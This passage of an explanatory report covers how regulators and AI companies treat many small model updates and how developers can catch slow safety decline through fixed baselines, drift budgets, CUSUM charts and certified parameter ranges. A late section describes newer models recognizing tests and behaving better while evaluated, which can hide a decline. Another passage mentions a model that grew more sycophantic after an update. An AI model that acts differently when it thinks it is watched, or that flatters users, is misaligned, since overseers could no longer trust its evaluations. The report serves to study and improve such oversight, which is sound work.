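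The company must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe this explanation has been materially undermined. More training, access to new tools or a serious incident could do that. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have stayed the same since the last report. Even immaterial changes count, so a company can't avoid the report by deciding that each of twenty small updates was immaterial. The company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, but that model needs a full assessment of its own.

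There is also an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
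- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full process itself, which means the company judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office received its report. Suppose a company fully assesses model A and then shows that model B is similarly safe. When it builds model C, it has to compare C with A, because B never had a full assessment. This rule prevents chains of comparisons like those that caused bio-creep in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

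One weak point in the protection is that a company may also use a model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, even if it never went through the full process. American law made a similar allowance for medical devices already on sale in 1976. The code still requires the company to know the older model well and to have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

The other weak point is that every full assessment can create a new reference. If the company judges B's risks acceptable after a full assessment, it can compare C with B, even if B is somewhat more dangerous than A. Risk can therefore rise from one assessment to the next as long as it stays within the range the company defines as acceptable.

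### California's "substantially modified" models

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides what counts as one. One company could count all the changes since its last transparency report, so that small updates would add up. Another could judge each update separately and, under the wording of this provision alone, keep making small updates indefinitely without publishing another report.

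SB 53 does add up computing power when it defines a frontier model. A model qualifies once its developer has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. If a company trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ calculations and then fine-tuned it three times with 0.05 × 10²⁶ each, the third round would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model, although no single round reached the limit. But the total determines only which models the law covers, and further training does not automatically lead to a new report.

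### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The FDA has turned the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues studied into guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Unlike the 2017 device guidance, it lets the manufacturer of an AI device get a list of future changes approved in its first application.

The manufacturer has to describe each planned change, explain how it will test the change, and assess the effects. It should compare the device with each change against the unchanged device, consider how one change might affect another, and discuss the collective effect of making them all. This is close to a cumulative baseline, except that the manufacturer draws it up before making the changes.

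That is manageable only if the list is short. Five optional changes allow 32 versions of the device, including the original, and nobody is likely to test them all. The FDA therefore recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can properly verify.

The law behind these plans also requires a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has such a plan to use the version from before any planned changes. This prevents a chain in which the new device is compared with a version that the manufacturer may have altered several times since the FDA's assessment.

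The approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Software that looks for tumours in scans has a narrow task, so its maker can say in advance what might go wrong. But retraining a chatbot can have side effects on unrelated tasks, and a list of planned changes would not show them.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Reference | Trigger | How small updates could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
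| Anthropic, 2023 | Last round of tests | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | They could not for more than three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Fourfold rise, or six months | They could wait for the six-month limit |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models with publicly analysed risks | Significantly greater capability, plus a Risk Report every three to six months | Each could stay close to the last analysed model until the next Risk Report |
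| OpenAI, April 2025 | Existing capability and safeguard reports | Plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Each gain could be small and expected |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not specified for later versions | Meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Each gain could be immaterial, until an alert |
| EU code | Last Model Report, or a safe reference model | Material change, plus six-monthly updates for the most capable models | Each could be immaterial until the six-monthly update |
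| California's SB 53 | Not specified | New or "substantially modified" model | The developer could judge each one separately |
| FDA change plans | Device with no planned changes | Any significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer could leave minor changes out of the plan, subject to the 2017 guidance |

The company policies focus mainly on growing capability and are much less suited to detecting a gradual loss of safety, such as the falling refusal rate in the earlier example. The European code is better at this because it can also require a new assessment when a model's behaviour changes.

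### Assessments that take longer than the next release

If a company releases a new model every 8 to 12 weeks, a six-month interval covers two or three releases. Shortening the interval helps only if the company can finish a useful assessment in that time. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

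Outside review adds to the delay. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, examined part of the August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

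Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, "highly capable" is a very high bar.

Companies can combine frequent, lighter tests with full assessments. The European code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points that the company sets in advance by time, computing power or stage of development. Poor results can lead to a full assessment. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.1 served a similar purpose, though its policy did not require them.

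Another solution is to slow down releases. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

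A 90-day wait would still have ended more than three weeks before METR published its review. Whether a company had to wait would also depend on what "much stronger" is measured against. If a law compared each model only with its predecessor, a company that improved its models in small steps might never have to wait.

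## How to measure an AI model against a cumulative baseline

A cumulative baseline can reveal small changes that add up. To use one, the developer has to keep an old version in working order, test it the same way as the new ones, and record what changed in between.

### What the developer has to keep

Developers need to save a working copy of the baseline version as well as its test scores, because they may later want to ask it new questions. The copy needs to include the system prompt, the safeguard filters and the settings along with the parameters.

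The settings used in a comparison can hide most of a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they sought more power or resources than their tasks needed. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave acceptable answers only 1 percentage point less often than a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a developer who compared the two copies only with reasoning on would have missed nearly all of the change.

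Outside researchers often can't keep a baseline, because companies run the models on their own computers. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that mark essays, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like the researchers'.

The developer also needs a stable set of test questions, to make scores comparable over the years, and a fresh set that covers new uses and new tricks. Part of the stable set should stay secret so that it does not leak into training data. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on both sets. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests filling the stable set with core tasks and known failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents behind the system change.

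Finally, the developer needs to log every update, including edits to the system prompt and filters. Each entry should give the reason for the change, the test results, and any assumption behind the approval, such as "the filter will catch what the model does not refuse". Chishti and colleagues also record the model's identifier and the time of each test, because a product can change under the same name.

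Developers can use the log and the saved versions to find the cause of a problem. If a fault appeared suddenly during 16 updates, they can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and keep halving until they identify the update, which takes four tests. A slow decline has no single starting point, but the log shows how much each update contributed.

### Comparing with several versions at once

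Suppose the baseline refuses 98 percent of harmful requests. The developer allows a loss of 1 percentage point in any comparison and never accepts a refusal rate below 95 percent.

| Update | Refusals (%) | Change from previous version | Change from baseline | Change from best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 98.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 98.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
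| 3 | 97.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 97.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 96.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

Every update passes the comparison with the previous version, but update 4 fails the comparison with the best version so far, and update 5 also fails the comparison with the baseline. If the decline continued at the same rate, the ninth update would be the first to fail the absolute limit.

Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it catches sudden drops and shows which update caused them. The best-scoring version needs a separate test to confirm that its score was not luck.

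The database company MongoDB once used a similar combination to track the speed of its software, according to *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020). It compared each result with the run just before, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, to catch both sudden drops in speed and many small changes that gradually slowed the software.

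A developer can also compare every pair of versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) does this for AI models that judge search results. For each pair, it reports the share of cases in which the older model agreed with a human and the newer one did not. It finds that going back to an older model after a successful upgrade can lose more correct judgments than the upgrade itself lost.

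*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model changes and found that average accuracy can rise while some answers get worse. No single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse, so the developer has to rerun the old questions to find them.

For the same reason, each risk needs its own absolute limit. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its tests on database code, format all its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. With a combined score, good database code could make up for a security violation. In a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

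### Setting a drift budget

A drift budget limits the total change since the last full reassessment. Exceeding it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, only that the last full assessment may no longer describe it. An invented budget might look like this:

| Measure | Limit since last full reassessment |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | Loss of 1 point |
| Requests the model handles differently | 10 percent |
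| Score on a capability index | Gain of 10 points |
| Time | Six months |

Exceeding any one limit would require a full reassessment. The budget includes gains in capability because existing safeguards may not be enough for a more capable model. The time limit is for changes that none of the measures detect.

The difficult part is choosing the thresholds. Nuclear regulators can base theirs on calculated accident frequencies, but AI developers have no equally well-established calculation. Chishti and colleagues set their own thresholds by intuition and call the choice an open problem. A threshold that is too strict causes constant false alarms, and one that is too loose lets serious declines through.

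After a full reassessment, the new version can become the baseline and the budget can start again. But repeated resets can themselves cause creep, as in the example of the heart monitor whose delay grew with each clearance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "bridge test", which compares each new baseline with the one it replaces. If the k-th replacement loses at most εₖ points, then:

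total loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The formula works because the losses from A to B and from B to C add up to the loss from A to C. A developer who wants to lose no more than 2 points overall must divide those 2 points among the replacements or keep testing against the original. The bound holds only if every bridge test uses the same measure and the same mix of requests.

### Telling a changed model from a changed test

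In an earlier example, a developer hid a decline by changing the model and the grader at the same time. Running the old model with the new grader separates the two effects:

- change in the test = old model on new test − old model on old test = 99 − 98 = +1
- change in the model = new model on new test − old model on new test = 98 − 99 = −1

METR has done this. According to a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR retested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on its updated set of tasks. It also ran the new models on the old tasks to add them to an existing trend line.

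Rerunning the baseline is useful even when the test hasn't changed. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session and found that its scores varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. A developer who compared today's model with last year's saved score could mistake such a difference for drift. Kaplan also asked each model every question twice. On one set of 180 questions, the two scores for the same model typically differed by about 3 points, so a single 2-point drop on that test would mean little.

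Another safeguard is to include a test whose result should never change. Daly and colleagues describe "canary" tests at MongoDB that measure the testing system instead of the software. If a canary result shifts, engineers treat the whole run as suspect and repeat it. *LLM Judges as Raters* also used canary questions, with the models' randomness set as low as possible. Those questions revealed within hours that Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn.

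The same study found that updates to AI graders changed how severely they marked, but not consistently in one direction. This counts against the idea that graders steadily become more lenient. Any one update could still hide a real decline or create a false one.

### Counting the requests a model handles differently

A score can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. If an update makes a model start refusing 1 percent of requests and start answering another 1 percent that it used to refuse, the refusal rate is unchanged, but the model handles 2 percent of requests differently.

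Abbas and colleagues use this share to measure drift between consecutive versions:

D(t, t+1) = share of requests on which versions t and t+1 act differently

"Act" here means the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing a payment. A change may be an improvement, so they treat it only as a reason to inspect the request. They note that the measure misses changes in an answer's content if the outcome type stays the same. The proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it.

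To measure accumulated change, the developer replaces version t with version 0, the baseline, and calculates D(0, t). The measure behaves like a distance. If versions 0 and 20 handle a request differently, at least one of the twenty updates in between must have changed it. The total is therefore never more than the sum of the steps:

D(0, n) ≤ D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(n−1, n)

Twenty updates that each change the model's response to 2 percent of requests can together change its response to up to 40 percent. The total depends on which requests each update affects. The table assumes that the model can only answer or refuse.

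| Which requests the updates change | Total changed after 20 updates |
|---|---|
| Different requests every time | 40% |
| A random 2 percent every time | About 28% |
| The same 2 percent, switching back and forth | 0% |

The consecutive-version measure would be 2 percent after every update in all three cases, so only a direct comparison with version 0 can distinguish them.

Comparing the last version directly with the first also includes noise only once, rather than at every step. In the study of compressed models, 1.3 percent of scores flipped between two runs of an unchanged model. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeat runs of the same version disagreed 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time. At 1.3 percent per comparison, twenty comparisons would add up to 26 percent for a model that never changed.

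### Adding up small shortfalls

Quality-control engineers have long used a running-total chart, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), to detect small but persistent changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. For an AI model, the formula is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far version t falls short of the baseline, and k is a shortfall small enough to ignore. S starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline. An alarm is triggered when S exceeds a chosen level.

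Suppose k is 0.5 points and the alarm level is 2.

| Update | Shortfall from baseline | Shortfall minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds at the fourth update, although no shortfall from the baseline was greater than 2 points. A chart that compared each version with the one before would never sound the alarm, because each loss was only 0.5 points and subtracting 0.5 every time would keep the chart at zero.

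The chart can also detect a decline sooner than a single comparison. In an earlier example, each update lost 0.2 points, and a test against the original version had about an 84 percent chance of detecting the decline by the tenth update. With the settings above and no measurement error, the chart would signal at the seventh update, when the total loss was 1.4 points.

But the chart also adds up any error in the baseline. If the baseline's measured refusal rate was 0.6 points too high by chance, every later version will seem to have dropped by 0.6 points, even if nothing has changed. The running total will grow by 0.1 each time and trigger a false alarm at the 21st update. The developer should therefore test the baseline on many more prompts than an ordinary version.

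Developers also cannot assume that settings for one model will suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for decline within long conversations instead of between versions. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with one new model and 1 of 18 with another. In some experiments, the decline began with the first turn, so the conversations used to define normal behaviour already contained it.

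*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a general case for monitoring refusals and unsafe answers continuously after release, because both can change when a company updates a model.

### How software teams find slow performance loss

Software companies have a similar problem with speed. Programmers change a product many times a day, and a change that slows it by 1 percent is easy to miss because test results vary by more than that even when the code stays the same.

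MongoDB's three comparisons raised an alert whenever a result changed by more than a set amount, by default 10 percent. This produced false alarms on noisy tests and missed small changes on steady ones. Over five months, the system generated 2,393 reports, which engineers narrowed to 160. Only 24 of those reflected a real change in performance.

The company then switched to change-point detection, which analyzes the whole series of results. The program compares the results before and after each point and picks the point where they differ most. It then shuffles the results many times to see whether chance alone could produce such a large difference. If not, it splits the series there and searches each part in the same way. In three months of 2019, this method directed engineers to 178 software versions, 126 of which matched an issue worth tracking.

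Other teams have adopted the approach. *Hunter* (Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source tool that replaces the shuffling with a standard statistical test, because shuffling could give different results for the same data. *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (2025), about the same tool under its later name, explains that the method considers the data before and after each point.

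That strength also causes delay. MongoDB needed at least three results from the slower software and typically got an alert five or six days after the change. An AI developer that tested only its public releases, eight weeks apart, would wait 16 weeks after the first result for the other two.

Short histories are a bigger obstacle. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods on data from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB and checked the results against changes that experts had marked. It scored each method from 0 to 1, penalizing both false alarms and misses. The average score was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series, which nobody could know in advance. The study left out any series with fewer than 50 results. A company that updated its model once a month would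 need more than four years to collect that many.

The methods also look mainly for abrupt changes, and Costa and colleagues suggest that slow trends may make change points harder to locate. CUSUM therefore seems better suited to a model with few updates and a gradual decline. Two studies that Costa and colleagues cite found that CUSUM reliably detected small changes in software performance with few false alarms. A developer could also collect results faster by testing unreleased versions, such as copies saved during training.

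### Keeping updates inside a certified region

A different approach is to prevent the decline during training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a model that meets a chosen standard, such as 90 percent accuracy on a task. They calculate a range for each parameter so that the model still meets the standard with any combination of values within those ranges. If later training pushes a parameter outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest edge.

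For example, a hypothetical filter with two parameters describes each request with two numbers, multiplies each number by a parameter and adds the results. It blocks the request if the total is at least 2. One dangerous request has the numbers 2 and 1, and the parameters start at 1.0 and 0.5, so the starting total is 2.5. If the parameters must stay within 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest possible total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.0, so the filter always blocks the request.

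Suppose each of ten updates would lower the first parameter by 0.03. The first six bring it to 0.82. The seventh would bring it to 0.79, so the method stops it at 0.8, and the last three can't lower it further. The ranges stay fixed from one update to the next, so many small steps can't add up to a value outside them.

For a real network with many layers, the method works out the range of possible outputs from one layer, feeds that range into the next, and continues to the last layer to find the worst case. This takes at most about four times as much computing as running the model normally. The method then searches for the widest ranges that still meet the standard. If the model learns several tasks in turn, the method calculates ranges for each task and allows only values in the overlap.

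The calculation covers only the examples used to test the standard. To extend the guarantee to new examples of the same kind, the model must beat the standard by a margin:

margin = √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and a β of 5 percent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point at the same β takes about 15,000 examples.

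In one experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits, two at a time. Its accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. In another experiment, which used photographs, the researchers updated only the last part of a larger network after the first task. They also trained a single layer to recognize hate speech from the numbers that existing language models use to represent text, without changing those models. After updating this layer on new collections of comments, they could still guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection.

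These experiments fall far short of updating a whole chatbot. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic with each layer, so in a deep network the method may have to freeze the early layers almost completely. Tight ranges can also leave the network too little room to learn. In one experiment on digits, the network reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task, but 73 percent when the researchers used samples from that task to decide which parameters to leave free.

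Computing time was not the main problem in these small tests, where learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds with ordinary training. For now, the method looks most practical for a small safeguard filter on top of a fixed model. The filter's guarantee would no longer hold if the developer changed the underlying model.

### When tests become too easy or leak

If both the baseline and the new version score close to 100 percent, the test has little room to show improvement and may be too easy to reveal a decline. Kaplan had this problem with the reasoning model. An AI judge gave the top mark of 7 to 97 percent of the replies from the copy trained on correct advice, and its scores did not show the change that appeared when reasoning was off.

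The remedy is to add harder questions before the old ones stop being useful, and to run the baseline on them too. Testing under more demanding settings can also help. The old questions are still worth keeping because a later version may start to fail them.

Leaked questions cause the opposite problem: they make a model look better than it is. The developer can detect this by running both the model and the baseline on the fresh set. The refusal rates below are invented.

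| | Stable test (%) | Fresh test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98 | 96 |
| New version | 98 | 93 |

The baseline scores 2 points lower on the fresh test, which suggests that the new requests are harder. But the new version scores 5 points lower, so it has probably become worse in a way that the stable test does not show. The stable test's questions may have leaked, or the developer may have tuned the model to them through repeated testing. Comparing scores on the public and secret parts of the stable set would help to distinguish these explanations.

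### When the baseline is unsafe or a hazard has no test

A baseline shows how much a model has changed, but not whether the starting point was acceptable. If the original model answered 10 percent of dangerous requests, a new version that also answers 10 percent is no worse but still isn't safe, so the absolute limit is necessary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* acknowledges that its bound does not prove that the first reference is good or that the chosen measures cover everything important. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise works only if the first model already meets the standard.

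Full assessments can also miss hazards, as OpenAI's pre-release tests missed sycophancy. Unlike plant engineers, AI developers can run a new test on every version they have kept. That would show whether the baseline already had the problem and, if not, which update introduced it. If the baseline had it, the developer needs to fix the model and assess it again before using it as a reference.

Measuring how many ordinary requests a model handles differently may give early warning of a hazard nobody has thought to test for. But the measure in RADE would probably have missed the sycophancy, since the model answered the requests both before and after the update. A developer would also have to compare the content of the answers.

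Another option is to read the model's internal numbers, though the results are hard to interpret. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice shifted a reading associated with power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then shifted it. The model trained on correct advice did not behave worse, so a large shift may be harmless. Comparing the shift with one from similar but harmless training helps show whether it is a problem.

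### When models recognize tests

A comparison across versions can fail if newer models are better at recognizing tests. The baseline may behave as usual while the new version behaves better than usual, which would hide some or all of a decline. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, the later Claude models suspected a test more often than Mythos 5.

Kaplan checked for this problem by asking two AI judges to rate how much the questions looked like tests. The average rating was 6 out of 7. However, answers to the most test-like questions drifted as much as the others, so Kaplan found no sign that recognizing the questions as tests had affected the results, but could not rule it out.

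Developers can base more questions on real conversations and record how often each version mentions being tested. If they have access to a model's internal numbers, they may also be able to adjust them so that the model behaves during tests as it does with real users. In one experiment that Kaplan cites, this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognized a test, but it might not work on a model that had learned to recognize tests by itself.

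### What it costs

A fixed baseline makes it possible to detect a slow decline with fewer prompts. In the earlier example, detecting a single 0.2-point loss took about 64,000 prompts per version, but detecting ten such losses together takes only about 900. Halving the smallest change a test can detect still requires about four times as many prompts. Kaplan found that a better grader would barely help, because most of the noise came from the models' own variation.

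Keeping old versions usable also takes work, because newer computers and software may not run them the same way. The largest expense is likely to be the full reassessments, especially if they include laboratory trials or outside review. How often they are needed depends on the drift budget and the pace of progress. At about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, progress would reach the invented budget's 10-point capability limit in between eight and nine months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, it would reach the capability limit in just over four months.
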